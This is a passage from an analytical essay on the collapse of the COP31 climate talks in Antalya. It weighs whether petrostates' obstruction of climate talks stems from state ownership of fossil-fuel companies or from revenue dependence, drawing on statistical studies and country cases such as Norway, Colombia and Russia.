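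The presidency released its final draft, the "Antalya Pact", early on Sunday. According to Das (2026), in *COP31 ends with no major deal*, it reaffirmed the 1.5°C goal while acknowledging that temperatures would probably exceed it, and set an ambition for electricity to supply 35% of final energy use by 2035. It also called for carbon capture on the scale of billions of tonnes. The draft omitted the phrase from Dubai, although Inquisitr's *COP31 climate talks fail as EU and vulnerable countries reject draft* (2026), citing the Associated Press, reports that it recalled the whole Dubai agreement.

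The EU, the UK and several climate-vulnerable countries rejected the draft in the final hours, according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026). Many developing countries were also unhappy, but about money, including the failure to decide on a proposed $120 billion target for adaptation finance. On Sunday afternoon the conference president, Murat Kurum, told the plenary that he saw no agreement and would not propose another text.

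The conference adopted decisions on many other subjects, including support for workers during the energy transition. The cover decision it did not adopt would not have been binding either.

### Two accounts of the collapse

The European Parliament's research service writes that Russia and a Saudi-led coalition of OPEC members blocked any language on fossil fuels, and that more than 130 parties refused the resulting text. Ireland's climate minister, Darragh O'Brien, speaking for the EU, said "some oil states" had hijacked the conference.

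In *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, Chatterjee and Kung (2026) blame the EU for the collapse. They wrote for Third World Network, an advocacy organisation based in Malaysia, and relied largely on unnamed sources. In their account, the EU threatened to walk out unless the text named the transition, while many developing countries were ready to adopt the pact despite its weaknesses on finance. They dispute the claim that 130 countries supported the EU's demand, saying that the Like-Minded Developing Countries, the Arab Group, the African Group and others, more than 100 countries in all, did not.

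The two totals cannot both be right as counts of separate camps, because the Convention has only 198 parties and at least 32 countries would have to be on both sides. The two accounts may also describe different demands. Reuters says the letter asked for a mention of the transition away from fossil fuels, whereas Chatterjee and Kung say the EU wanted the roadmap included. A government could easily support the first and not the second. The conference never voted on the pact, so nobody knows how many countries would have refused it. More than 130 reportedly supported the letter, but fewer might have refused the pact.

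Both sides also complained of unequal access to the presidency. European, island, Latin American, Asian and African negotiators told Reuters that Saudi officials had regular access, while others struggled to get meetings. Chatterjee and Kung report that several developing-country groups had not been consulted since 19 November and suspected that only developed countries were being heard. Turkey's presidency denied favouring anyone. The final draft gives the first complaint more support, because it met both Saudi demands.

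### Which refusal was obstruction?

The EU and the UK stopped a decision at COP31, but the definition of obstruction used here depends on purpose, and both said they wanted a stronger agreement. The UK's Department for Energy Security and Net Zero wrote in *UK Government position on COP31 Outcome* (2026) that the draft "moves us backwards on the science". The EU argued that accepting the draft would put the Paris Agreement at risk, according to The Brussels Times' *EU rejects COP31 decision, citing failure to address science and fossil fuels* (2026). Both mainly demanded wording that every party, including Saudi Arabia, had accepted three years earlier.

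Saudi Arabia also stated its terms, which were consistent with its older argument that a climate treaty should limit emissions without choosing between fuels. A delegate from an Asian country told Reuters that the Saudis treated these terms as non-negotiable, even existential. A firm refusal alone would only show hard bargaining, and the EU was just as firm. The evidence for obstruction is that Saudi Arabia won broad exceptions in Dubai in return for accepting the phrase, then resisted repeating it at later conferences, even with those exceptions. A hard bargainer would have had less reason to reopen a deal it had already shaped.

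The presidency's draft partly determines which side appears to be blocking. The final draft in Antalya left out fossil fuels, so the countries that wanted to name them had to object. If Kurum had included the Dubai phrase, Saudi Arabia would have had to object in plenary or give way, as it had in Dubai. Roadmap supporters faced the same choice in Belém and accepted a weaker result, which is why few people called them obstructive then. Someone who looked only at the last objection would classify the same governments differently from one year to the next, though they wanted much the same thing both years.

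Failure was also worse for the EU and the islands than for Saudi Arabia, because a year without new language on fossil fuels delays what they want but does no harm to Saudi oil sales. The EU's refusal therefore makes little sense as a delaying tactic. It could still have been a mistake. The British government itself said after the conference that "what has previously been agreed is still agreed". If so, the Dubai phrase would have survived a pact that left it out, and the EU may have given up the rest of the text to avoid a fairly small loss. But the EU could reasonably have feared that a cover decision promoting carbon capture without mentioning fossil fuels would become the starting point for later talks.

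A lesser-known dispute in the same plenary gives clearer evidence about Russia. Parties were deciding whether to continue a work programme in which they exchange experience on cutting emissions. One paragraph of the draft decision said that these exchanges should take account of the global stocktake "as appropriate" and respect each country's right to set its own plans. Russia and the Arab Group objected to linking the programme to the stocktake decision, which contains the Dubai phrase. China then proposed, on behalf of the Like-Minded Developing Countries, to delete the paragraph (Chatterjee 2026, *Failure to agree on continuation of Mitigation Work Programme*). Russia replied that it objected to adopting the decision at all, and Kurum postponed the matter to the next session.

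Russia had rejected the deletion of the paragraph it had just complained about. It may have explained other objections in private, but the public exchange looks much more like obstruction than bargaining. The Arab Group's conduct is harder to classify. It said it had come ready to continue the programme, but because Russia rejected the deletion, nobody learned whether that change would have satisfied the group.

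### The absence of the United States

The United States is the world's largest oil producer, and private companies own nearly all of its oil industry. Under President Joe Biden, the United States helped negotiate the Dubai phrase. After Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, the government began leaving the Paris Agreement, and a year later it announced that it would also leave the Convention. The BBC's *What was agreed on climate change at COP30 in Brazil?* reports that the United States sent no national officials to COP30. The country sent no delegation to COP31 either.

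Several negotiators told Reuters that this had strengthened Saudi Arabia. At earlier conferences the United States and China had often worked out a compromise that others could accept. Singapore's environment minister, Grace Fu, said that the limits of the discussion had become less clear without one or two major players to define them. Saudi Arabia also no longer risked a dispute with its most important ally over the wording.

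But the American absence can explain only part of what happened. Biden's negotiators were still in Baku in 2024 when the Arab Group refused to discuss fossil fuels, though Trump had just won the election and other governments knew American promises might not last. OPEC had resisted even earlier, in Dubai. The withdrawal probably made it easier for Saudi Arabia to hold a position it already had.

Saudi Arabia's finances had also changed. *Saudi Arabia accused of playing spoiler after COP failure* (2026), an AFP report in Muser Press, says the regional war that began in February damaged the tourism and aviation businesses that were meant to replace oil, and cites an International Monetary Fund forecast that the economy would shrink by 3.3% in 2026. Anna Jacobs, a security analyst at the Arab Gulf States Institute, expected the country to depend on oil for longer and was not surprised that it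 resisted more aggressively. The exposure explanation predicts this response, since the state's ownership of Aramco had barely changed. But Antalya was the first COP since the war began and the second without American national officials, so it cannot show on its own whether the war or the American absence mattered more.

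## What counts and statistical studies show

Saudi Arabia's conduct in Antalya fits the exposure explanation, but one country's conduct at one conference can fit several explanations. Counts and statistical comparisons cover more meetings and countries, but the main studies measure either negotiating conduct or state ownership, not both, so none can fully separate the effect of ownership from that of exposure.

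### Counting Saudi objections

In a University of Oslo master's thesis that CICERO also published, Flisnes counted 45 obstructive acts by Saudi Arabia in conference reports from 2012 to 2018. Of these, 22 came before governments agreed on the Paris text and 23 after. The second period was shorter, so if the count covers full calendar years, the average rose from 5.5 acts a year to 7.7. With so few acts, this difference could easily be due to chance, but the count still supports Flisnes's conclusion that Saudi Arabia had not moved beyond obstruction.

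The count of objections is little help in judging the effect of ownership, because the Saudi state owned all of Aramco throughout. It also doesn't fit the simplest version of the exposure explanation especially well. The oil price more than halved between mid-2014 and early 2016, so a year's delay protected less income after Paris than before, yet the objections did not become rarer. But a government that expected prices to recover would still have wanted to protect its later sales, and one short of money may have cared more about the income it had left.

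It is also hard to know whether 45 is a large number, because Flisnes did not count any other country's objections. Campaigners at the conferences give a mock award, the Fossil of the Day, to governments they accuse of blocking progress. De Pryck and colleagues list Saudi Arabia, the EU, Norway, the United States and Japan among the recipients in 2015. In 2016 the recipients included the EU, Australia and Turkey, but not Saudi Arabia. The awards are a poor measure of obstruction, because campaigners may prefer to shame governments that respond to shame, but they do suggest that Flisnes would have found some objections from other countries.

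The count would miss objections in closed meetings and give a brief complaint about the timetable the same weight as an objection that stops a decision. The total also depends on which tactics the researcher looks for. Flisnes used seven types, whereas the Climate Social Science Network lists 14. One of the 14 is denying the credibility of evidence, as when several parties at a session in June 2025 insisted on merely taking note of reports by the World Meteorological Organization. A researcher using the longer list would probably find more acts in the same records.

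### Positions before the Copenhagen conference

Bailer and Weiler (2015), in *A Political Economy of Positions in Climate Change Negotiations*, asked why some governments took more cooperative positions than others before the 2009 Copenhagen conference. They coded 43 official documents, with more than 1,600 pages of proposed legal text that governments submitted over two years, and interviewed delegates from 56 countries to check the coding. The documents and interviews agreed closely on emission targets (a correlation of 0.92) and less closely on climate finance (0.69).

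The first issue was how far developed countries as a group should cut their emissions by 2020. The second was whether those countries' payments for emission cuts in developing countries should be voluntary or compulsory. On each issue, Bailer and Weiler treated a country as more cooperative the closer its position was to the median, because they reasoned that a deal is most likely near the middle.

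This is a reasonable measure of how easily a country could join a compromise, but a poor one of obstruction. The median demand was a 42.5% cut. The table compares the two most extreme demands with that of an invented country.

| Country | Cut it wanted from developed countries | Distance from the median |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | 25% | 17.5 points |
| Invented country | 36% | 6.5 points |
| Bolivia | 49% | 6.5 points |

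Bolivia wanted the deepest cuts of any country and the invented country wanted much shallower ones, but the measure rates them as equally cooperative. If petrostates pushed for shallower cuts and threatened islands pushed for deeper ones, it would rate both as uncooperative without distinguishing between them.

The measure may also overstate how cooperative oil exporters in the G77 were. Developing countries on average demanded cuts of 42.2%, almost exactly the median, while developed countries offered 31.1%. Where a government made no submission of its own on an issue, Bailer and Weiler used the positions of its negotiating groups. A petrostate that said nothing about targets could therefore count as highly cooperative because its group had asked other countries for deep cuts. Saudi Arabia's usual methods, such as disputing agendas or linking one item to another, would not affect its score.

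Bailer and Weiler expected countries with larger fossil-fuel industries to take less cooperative positions. They measured the industry by the share of GDP that came from oil, gas and coal, and found no significant effect on either issue. This is evidence against the exposure explanation, but how strong it is depends on how large an effect the data could have missed. In their model, if *b* is the estimated effect of one percentage point of GDP, a country with a fossil share 50 points higher has its distance from the median multiplied by:

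*e*^(50*b*)

Their published estimates, which are rounded, imply roughly the following for that 50-point difference:

| Issue | Best estimate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Emission targets | 10% closer to the median | 39% closer to 34% further away |
| Climate finance | 16% further away | 13% closer to 56% further away |

The data are therefore compatible with no effect, but also with a fairly large one in the expected direction. Including the fossil-fuel share made the test less precise, because missing figures reduced the sample from 134 countries to 110 for targets and 111 for finance. If several heavily dependent exporters were among the countries dropped, the study lost some of its most informative cases.

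The model also controls for democracy, which is a further reason for caution. On finance, countries with larger fossil-fuel industries took significantly less cooperative positions, but the association was no longer significant once Bailer and Weiler added one or two other variables. Fossil-fuel wealth and democracy were negatively correlated in their data. If oil money helps rulers avoid democracy, and undemocratic governments then take less cooperative positions, controlling for democracy removes part of the effect of oil. The control is right if undemocratic governments would have behaved this way without oil, but the study does not establish which explanation is true.

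The results for economic power were clearer. The expected distance from the median position on emission targets was 2.4 points for the smallest economy in the sample and 6.0 for the largest. Large economies also took less cooperative positions on finance. This supports the view that governments with more influence feel freer to hold out, regardless of what they own.

More vulnerable countries took positions closer to the median on finance, but not on targets. This partly supports the theory that governments weigh the cost of a treaty against climate damage. Vulnerable countries might have had good reason to stay away from the median on targets, since a compromise could have left them with more warming than they could bear.

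### The groups the treaty created

The Convention gave developing countries another reason to resist commitments. It listed the industrialised countries in Annex I and exempted all other parties from binding targets. Castro and Kammerer (2021), in *The institutionalization of a cleavage*, tested whether this division changed how governments treated one another. They recorded when one country agreed or disagreed with another, using Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports from 1995 to 2013.

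Countries were more likely to side with members of their own group, even after Castro and Kammerer controlled for many other similarities and ties between countries. The effect was stronger among the exempt countries, although they differed far more in wealth and politics than the industrialised ones. Castro and Kammerer attribute this mainly to the exemption, which the exempt countries shared an interest in keeping. They found no support for the alternative explanation that countries in a group gradually came to identify with one another.

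Argentina's experience shows how the incentive worked. In 1998 it wanted to adopt a voluntary emission target, but under the rules it could only do so by joining Annex I. That might have affected the aid it received and put pressure on other developing countries to give up their exemptions too.

This explains some conduct that might otherwise look like the defence of oil. Saudi Arabia had an exemption to protect, and would have had one without oil. It does not explain the conduct of Russia, which was in Annex I, or Saudi resistance to scientific findings that imposed no commitment on anyone. Castro and Kammerer's data also show who sided with whom, not who delayed the talks. A country can agree with its allies while the whole group obstructs a decision, or disagree with them to reach a compromise. The data stop two years before the Paris Agreement, which formally ended the rigid division.

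### Government changes to a scientific summary

In a conference draft, *Government Influence in Information Production of International Organizations*, Bayer and Crippa (2024) examined conduct more directly by asking which governments tried hardest to change the IPCC's 2022 summary on ways to reduce emissions. Governments sent written comments on a draft from November 2021, and their delegates went through a revised version line by line in March and April 2022.

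Bayer and Crippa report that governments interfered more when their economies relied heavily on carbon emissions. This supports the exposure explanation, at least in its broad form, and suggests the conduct recorded in Madrid in 1995 was part of a wider pattern. It does not show whether state ownership mattered, because a country can rely on carbon through private companies. Relying on emissions also differs from relying on oil income, since a country that burns imported coal may rely on carbon as much as an oil exporter does.

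The study also measured how much the text changed, on a scale where 1 means two versions are identical and 0 means they share nothing. Compared with the draft, the average paragraph scored 0.51 in the version revised after written comments and 0.39 in the final summary. Much of the change therefore happened before delegates met. Some of it may have been ordinary editing by the scientists, so the scores alone do not measure political pressure. But they suggest that researchers who study only the final meeting will miss much of what governments do.

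### Oil dependence and policy at home

Studies of domestic policy have found a more consistent effect of oil dependence. Michael (2025), in *When do oil autocracies formally commit to climate change mitigation?*, compared 33 authoritarian oil and gas exporters to examine why some adopted many more renewable-energy policies than others from 2005 to 2019. Vietnam adopted 37, Kuwait six and Sudan none.

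Michael measured dependence by oil and gas rents (the value of production minus the cost of extraction) as a share of GDP. States with higher rents adopted fewer renewable-energy policies, after allowing for wealth, political stability, vulnerability to climate change and several other differences. The published estimate implies that a state with rents higher by 10 percentage points of GDP adopts about 24% fewer such policies, with a 95% range of roughly 11% to 35%.

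The value of oil and gas produced per person had no significant effect of its own. This fits the exposure explanation better than one based on the industry's size, because the economy's dependence on oil was what mattered. Vietnam also has a state oil company, so owning one evidently does not prevent a government from adopting many renewable-energy policies. But Michael did not include ownership in the analysis, so the effect of dependence could partly reflect differences in how these states control their companies.

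The sample raises doubts too. Michael defines it as autocracies that typically earned more than $1,000 per person a year from oil and gas and were usually net exporters. It includes Georgia even though Georgia's rents averaged 0.1% of GDP, which is hard to reconcile with that threshold. Vietnam accounts for about 13% of the policies counted. A few countries with little oil and active energy ministries could have strengthened the result considerably. The 474 yearly observations also come from only 33 countries, many of which changed little from one year to the next, so they contain less independent information than 474 unrelated observations would.

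Michael also found that the effect of dependence was weaker in states with fewer international investment ties and disappeared in those with many diplomatic ties. The second finding would matter for negotiations, because it suggests that concern for reputation can offset an interest in oil. But that finding is less secure than the main result, because it did not hold when Michael analysed autocracies with multiparty elections separately from those without them.

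Tadadjeu and colleagues (2023), in *Are resource-rich countries less responsive to global warming?*, studied both developed and developing countries. According to Michael's summary, countries more dependent on oil rents had less stringent climate policies. Tadadjeu and colleagues attribute this partly to lobbying by the oil industry and partly to the damage that oil dependence does to democracy. Bailer and Weiler could have missed the second effect because they controlled for democracy. Tadadjeu and colleagues also found that producing a lot of oil had the opposite effect from depending on it. Private oil companies could lobby as well as state ones, so these results support the exposure explanation without ruling out a separate effect of ownership.

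Across 108 authoritarian states between 1990 and 2021, a rise of $1,000 in annual oil and gas income per person was associated with about half a tonne more greenhouse gas emissions per person (around 7% of the average). The increase was about 0.48 tonnes where legislatures and other bodies had little power to investigate the ruler, compared with 0.13 tonnes where they had much more power. This fits the regime-survival argument, in which oil money is less useful to a ruler who has to account for it. Whether a state had a nationalised oil company made little difference to these estimates. Oil income therefore appears to matter even among states with similar ownership, but this does not rule out a separate effect of ownership.

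### Why domestic policy is a weak guide to negotiating conduct

A government can support renewable energy at home and still obstruct a treaty. A petrostate that burns oil in its own power stations can export more oil if it switches them to solar, but it would lose from a decision that persuaded its customers to switch too. The number of renewable-energy policies could therefore rise while the government's aims in the UN talks stay the same.

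Emissions have a similar weakness. Extracting oil uses energy, and companies often burn off unwanted gas at the wells, so emissions may rise with production whatever the government's climate policy. Most of the carbon in exported oil, however, counts towards the emissions of the country that burns it, so a petrostate's own emissions can be small compared with the amount of carbon it sells. Michael also acknowledges that a government can pass a law without cutting emissions.

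These studies are therefore better evidence about motive than about conduct in negotiations. They make it more plausible that dependence on oil discourages climate action, but they cannot show that such dependence makes a delegation dispute an agenda or reject a compromise. The results from the IPCC summary are more relevant to that question, although they come from a single document.

### State ownership and emissions

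Grosman, Musacchio and Schnyder, writing in LSE Business Review before COP28, came closest to testing ownership itself. For each of 76 countries, they counted how many of the ten largest companies the government controlled, with control defined as more than half of the votes. They compared this number with the country's carbon dioxide emissions per dollar of GDP.

Countries with more state-controlled companies generally had higher emissions for the size of their economies. The same was true among OPEC members and their partners. But among countries in the EU carbon market, which caps total emissions through tradable allowances, those with more state-controlled companies had lower emissions. Grosman and colleagues conclude that state ownership can help with climate policy when a government combines it with the right regulation.

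The comparison does not control for oil dependence, income or political system. A state may own many large companies because it has a large oil industry, and have high emissions for the same reason, so ownership would be correlated with emissions even if it had no effect on them. This limits how far the overall result supports the ownership explanation, and how far the reversal supports the argument that governments can redirect companies they own.

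The reversal has other possible explanations too. Most members of the carbon market are wealthy democracies that had climate policies before they joined. Some also have large state companies that produce mostly nuclear or hydroelectric power, such as EDF in France and Statkraft in Norway. These companies would lower a country's emissions with or without a carbon market. A better test would follow the same companies before and after the cap took effect, and compare state-owned ones with private ones in the same industry.

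The measure of ownership is also broad, counting a bank or a telephone company the same as an oil producer. It leaves out minority stakes, even those that give the government effective control. The charts plot averages for groups of countries, which makes the trend easier to see but hides how much individual countries differ from it. The emissions figures are for 2020, when the pandemic disrupted output and energy use.

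Grosman and colleagues found separately that electricity production emitted more greenhouse gas in countries where the state owned more of the electricity industry. This comparison at least measures ownership and emissions in the same industry. But it covers only domestic emissions, and many of those state companies burn coal in countries with no oil to export, so it does little to explain why petrostates obstruct.

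### The difficulty of separating ownership from dependence

Larger samples might not solve the problem, because most states that depend heavily on oil also own their oil companies. When two possible causes occur together, a statistical model has few cases from which to estimate the effect of each. If the correlation between ownership and dependence is *r*, the uncertainty in the estimated effect of ownership grows by a factor of:

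1 / √(1 − *r*²)

With an illustrative correlation of 0.9, the uncertainty is about 2.3 times as large as if the two were unrelated. Researchers would need about five times as many countries to make up for this, and the Convention has only 198 parties. With a correlation of 0.7, they would need about twice as many. A study could therefore easily find no statistically significant effect of ownership even if ownership mattered a great deal.

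Following countries over time would help, since some governments have sold shares in their oil companies or nationalised private ones. Castro and Kammerer's method of coding the daily reports could produce a record of many countries' conduct. Researchers could then add each state's shareholding and oil revenue for every year and see whether conduct changed when only one of the two did. However, governments often nationalise when oil prices are high, so ownership and revenue can rise together.

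## Cases that separate ownership from dependence

A few governments own much of an industry that adds little to their budgets, and a few others depend on taxes from an industry they do not own. Their conduct helps with the question that the statistical studies leave open, although none is a clean experiment. In the table, revenue exposure is high if the industry supplies more than about 5% of state income. The placements are approximate.

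| | High revenue exposure | Low revenue exposure |
|---|---|---|
| **Large public stake** | Saudi Arabia, Russia, Kazakhstan, Norway, Colombia (oil and gas); China (tobacco) | Japan (tobacco) |
| **Small public stake or none** | Indonesia (tobacco) | United States, Canada, Australia (oil, gas and coal) |

Most large oil exporters own an oil company, so oil offers few examples for two of the four cells. Tobacco provides the missing examples, because several governments own cigarette makers and nearly all negotiated a treaty on smoking. The cell with the most oil exporters is also informative, because it includes both Saudi Arabia and Norway, which have behaved very differently.

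### Norway: a large owner that supports the treaties

The Norwegian state owns 67% of Equinor, the country's largest oil company, and holds direct stakes in many oil and gas fields. *The contested political economy of Norway's oil and gas industry* puts petroleum exports at 18% of GDP and 42% of all exports. That makes Norway a petrostate under the definition used here, though many scholars would not call it one.

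Norskpetroleum.no's *The government's revenues* separates what the state earns as an owner from what it collects in tax. These are its estimates for 2025:

| Source of income | Billion kroner | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Taxes and fees | 382.3 | 58% |
| Direct stakes in fields | 238.9 | 36% |
| Equinor dividend | 34.6 | 5% |
| Total | 655.8 | 100% |

Ownership seems to supply about two-fifths of Norway's petroleum income, but the state would collect most of that share through tax if private companies owned the assets. Norway taxes petroleum profits at a marginal rate of 78%. If private companies had owned the state's field stakes and paid that rate on the same cash flow, the state would have lost about 53 billion kroner. Losing the Equinor dividend as well would have raised the loss to about 87 billion, or 13% of its petroleum income. These estimates are rough, because cash flow differs from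 taxable profit and the state would also have been paid for its shares. Still, if Norway sold its field stakes and Equinor shares, it would remain almost as exposed to a limit on oil as before.

Despite that exposure, Norway has argued for stronger wording on fossil fuels. *Bad Santa*, a critical account from the German political foundation Rosa Luxemburg Stiftung, acknowledges that Norway pushed for a phase-out in Dubai. In Antalya, Norway was one of the countries that wanted the Dubai phrase "transition away" restored (Carbon Brief, *23 countries call for COP31 cover text to include 'transition away'*, 2026). Øvrebø's *Strid om fossil energi* ("Dispute over fossil energy", 2026) reports that Norway then rejected the final draft as a step backwards from earlier agreements, while Russia and the Arab countries supported it.

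This support has required little sacrifice from Norway so far. According to Rosa Luxemburg Stiftung, Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre said the Dubai decision would mean nothing for Norwegian oil and gas. In a plan for "phasing out emissions, not industries", quoted by Argus Media, the government says Norway will not prepare a strategy for the end of its oil and gas production. Oil output in 2025 was the highest since 2009, and the Norwegian Ministry of Energy's *Revised national budget 2026* (2026) promises to help companies explore for more.

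Norway is also far from its 2030 target of cutting emissions by at least 55% from 1990. It has cut them by 14.1% so far, according to Norway's News in English's *Norway embarrassed at climate summit, but won’t stop pumping oil* (2026). The state can cover a shortfall by paying for emission reductions abroad, according to the government's *Norwegian Global Emission Reduction Initiative*. Before the Paris conference, Norway's chief negotiator, Aslak Brun, said the country would not accept an agreement that excluded market mechanisms, which allow such purchases, Norway's News in English reported. De Pryck and colleagues add that Norway, like Saudi Arabia, promoted carbon capture in IPCC reports.

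One policy that does impose a cost is Norway's carbon tax, introduced in 1991. In 2025, the rate for burning gas on offshore platforms was 944 kroner a tonne. But the tax applies to emissions from producing oil and gas, which are small compared with those from burning the fuel. Counting emissions from burning exported fuels would multiply Norway's total about tenfold.

Norway asked for wording that, if other countries acted on it, would shrink the market for its main export. A sceptic could dismiss this as empty talk, especially since Norway could rely on Saudi Arabia to resist the same wording. But a government that shared Saudi Arabia's aims could have stayed silent and let others object.

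The difference probably lies in how much a loss would hurt. Norway puts its petroleum income into a savings fund and limits spending from it with a fiscal rule. The fund held about 19,800 billion kroner at the end of 2024. A treaty that cut Norway's 2025 petroleum income by a tenth would have cost about 66 billion kroner, a third of 1% of the fund. The same cut would have increased Saudi Arabia's expected deficit by a quarter. Norway's fund also owns shares in thousands of companies around the world, and warming would harm some of them, so Norway holds assets on both sides of the contest that Colgan and colleagues describe.

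Norway is strong evidence against the idea that owners of oil companies must obstruct. It also counts against the simplest exposure explanation, which is based only on oil's share of income and leaves out savings. Nobody has yet asked Norway to accept a binding limit on production, so we don't know how it would behave under the kind of agreement that would hurt it most.

### The United States, Canada and Australia: resistance without a public stake

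Private companies own most of the fossil-fuel industry in these three countries, and the industry provides a small part of national government income. The ownership and exposure explanations would both predict little obstruction, yet all three countries have at times resisted climate agreements.

Resistance in the United States has worked mainly through domestic politics. Companies and their allies lobbied and paid for campaigns against climate science, legislators opposed binding targets, and presidents could not or would not ratify the Kyoto Protocol. In July 1997, five months before the Kyoto conference, the Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any agreement that set limits for rich countries alone or seriously harmed the American economy. President Bill Clinton's government signed the protocol but never sent it to the Senate. De Pryck and colleagues cite research that attributes the failure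 to ratify almost entirely to conflicts within the executive branch and the legislature. They also cite research that explains Donald Trump's first withdrawal from the Paris Agreement mainly by domestic politics and his personal preferences.

A coal mine or oil field is a source of local jobs, campaign donations and votes even if it contributes little to the national treasury. Revenue exposure leaves out these interests, so it underestimates how hard a democracy may resist limits on coal or oil.

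Australia's coal and gas companies remained private while the country's position on climate limits changed. Australia obtained a Kyoto target that let its emissions rise by 8%, but still refused to ratify the protocol until a new government took office in late 2007. De Pryck and colleagues cite research that attributes Australia's place among the laggards to fossil-fuel lobbying. By 2026 Australia was leading the climate negotiations in Antalya.

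Canada did have a national oil company, Petro-Canada, which the government founded in 1975 and began to privatise in 1991. The state still owned nearly a fifth of it when Canada ratified the Kyoto Protocol in 2002. It sold its last shares in 2004, and Canada left the protocol in 2011. If ownership explained resistance to limits, Canada should have resisted more while the state held shares than after it sold them. But this is only one country, and other things changed too. Production from the oil sands grew, Canada was clearly going to miss its target, and Stephen Harper's Conservatives replaced the Liberals who had ratified the protocol.

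Alberta, a Canadian province, comes closer to high dependence on oil without a state producer. It relies heavily on royalties from private oil companies and has fought federal limits on the industry's emissions. Campaigners at COP28 gave Alberta a Fossil of the Day award, the only one that went to a province. But Alberta has no vote in the UN talks, so it can influence them only through the Canadian government.

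These cases show that states can resist limits without a public stake. A stake may still add to resistance, since a state can have several independent reasons to obstruct. The cases also suggest that private ownership changes the form of resistance, because a private company has to win a government's support and can lose it at the next election. The United States helped write the Dubai phrase under one president and sent no delegation to Antalya under the next. Saudi Arabia's position has been far steadier, though the absence of elections may explain that better than its ownership of Aramco.

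### Colombia: one state company, two opposite policies

Colombia is a useful test because its government reversed its position while its ownership of the oil industry stayed the same. The state owns most of Ecopetrol. *Colombia's new president signals energy policy shift, backs oil and gas* (Grattan, 2026) describes the company as one of the country's largest sources of government revenue and export earnings.

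Gustavo Petro, a leftist, became president of Colombia in 2022. Dunne (2026), in *What change of power in Colombia could mean for world's fossil-fuel transition*, reports that under his government Colombia became the first large oil and gas producer to promise to stop expanding its fossil-fuel industry. Petro announced support in Dubai for a proposed treaty to control the production and use of fossil fuels, and his environment minister, Irene Vélez Torres, led the calls in Belém for a roadmap for the transition away from them. Colombia then co-hosted a conference on the transition in April 2026.

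Unlike Norway, Colombia gave something up for its position. Existing wells kept producing, but the government stopped awarding exploration contracts. Petro also used the state's influence over Ecopetrol. In 2024 the company pulled out of a $3.6 billion purchase of shale-oil assets in Texas. The following year Petro proposed that it sell its existing operations in the same region, and its share price fell. Those operations produced about 14% of Ecopetrol's output, and analysts valued them at up to $5.5 billion, according to Energy Connects' *Ecopetrol Shares Drop As Petro Proposes Shale Operation Sale* (2025). A president has no comparable way to make a private company give up a legal investment in another country.

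Petro's ally lost the presidential election in June 2026 to Abelardo de la Espriella, a hard-right candidate who promised "fracking to the max". At his inauguration in August, de la Espriella called rebuilding Ecopetrol an absolute priority. Semafor's *Colombia's new president wants to revive oil and gas sector* (2026) reports that he has also pledged to lift the ban on new exploration licences.

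Colombia's diplomacy changed within months. By mid-November it had left the coalition it had helped found at the April conference, according to PBS News' *Coalition to move away from fossil fuels presses ahead without Colombia* (2026). The new environment minister, Fabio Arjona, blamed restrictions on gas for shortages that had pushed some industries to dirtier fuels. *Histeria ambiental* (2026), in the Argentine newspaper Página 12, described Colombia as going to COP31 to attack the climate agenda. That is a sharp break with Petro, though giving a hostile speech is different from blocking a decision.

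The reversal resulted mainly from an election, as similar reversals have in the United States. Ownership cannot explain it, because the state controlled Ecopetrol before and after, and neither can a sudden change in dependence.

Dependence may still have shaped the choices that voters had. Before the election, most of the prominent candidates, including some from the centre-left, wanted to put oil and gas back at the centre of energy policy, according to Energy Connects' *Colombia Warms to Fossil Fuels as Climate Agenda Fizzles*. A country that earns much of its income from oil can elect a government that campaigns against oil, but that government may struggle to get its successors to keep the policy. Petro used state ownership to restrain the company, and de la Espriella intends to use it to expand the company.

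### Russia and Kazakhstan: what state and private companies say

If ownership shapes how an oil industry approaches climate policy, state-owned and private companies in the same country should discuss climate change differently. *Beyond ownership structures* (Martus, Poberezhskaya and colleagues, 2026) tested this in Russia and Kazakhstan, two authoritarian exporters that depend heavily on fossil fuels. It compared four oil companies in each country, two classified as state-owned and two as private, by coding how 139 corporate documents from 2015 to 2024 discussed climate change.

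Both kinds of company presented climate change as a business opportunity, especially for gas, and described themselves as good global citizens. After the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, three of the four Russian companies began to argue that geopolitical conflict was undermining climate action. The only theme that separated the groups was good national citizenship. State companies said they served the government's climate agenda and helped write its laws. Among the companies classified as private, only Lukoil did the same.

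Martus and colleagues conclude that ownership alone has limited influence on a company's climate agenda in these countries. An authoritarian government can influence private companies through taxes, contracts and informal pressure, so it doesn't need to own shares to make them loyal.

The study's classification of firms is a weakness. It counts Tengizchevroil as state-owned, but Chevron owns half of it, ExxonMobil a quarter and Kazakhstan's state company only a fifth. It counts Karazhanbasmunay as private while noting that a government partly owns its parent company. Errors like these could hide a real difference between state and private firms. But correcting the largest one would strengthen the conclusion, because Tengizchevroil would become a second private firm that used the state firms' language of national service.

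The four companies classified as state-owned also supplied most of the documents, 105 compared with 34 from the private companies. Lukoil supplied 14 of those 34. It was the only private company with full reports and the only one in which the researchers found the national theme. The other private companies may have said less about serving the state because they published less.

Companies write their reports for investors and officials, and the reports may not reflect what a company wants in private. Rosneft's reports are diplomatic, but its chief executive, Igor Sechin, has called the energy transition a form of "neocolonialism". The study is therefore better evidence about public loyalty than about influence on negotiators. It does cite other research attributing Russia's delay in ratifying the Paris Agreement, until 2019, to resistance from fossil-fuel interests.

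Kazakhstan ratified the Paris Agreement in 2016, although it too has a national oil company and depends on oil. Joining early required little of it, because its target was only a 15% cut in emissions from 1990 levels without international support. Kazakhstan also relies more on Western investors, which gave it a reason to appear cooperative. For these two countries, knowing who owns the oil companies adds little to what their dependence on oil and their foreign relations already suggest.

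In other cases, ownership may matter more. Martus and colleagues cite a study of the world's ten largest oil and gas companies in which the state-owned ones did less about climate change than the private ones, which faced pressure from campaigners and shareholders. Where such pressure exists, a public stake could protect a company from it.

### State tobacco companies and the WHO convention

Governments negotiated the World Health Organization's Framework Convention on Tobacco Control between 2000 and 2003. It commits parties to measures such as health warnings and advertising restrictions, and encourages higher taxes. Like a climate treaty, it threatened an industry that some negotiating states owned.

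China's state monopoly makes nearly all the country's cigarettes, and the agency that regulates it has largely the same leadership and staff. Officials from that agency joined China's delegation. Japan's finance ministry owned two-thirds of Japan Tobacco when the talks began. Japanese law also made the ministry responsible for the industry's healthy development and for tobacco revenue.

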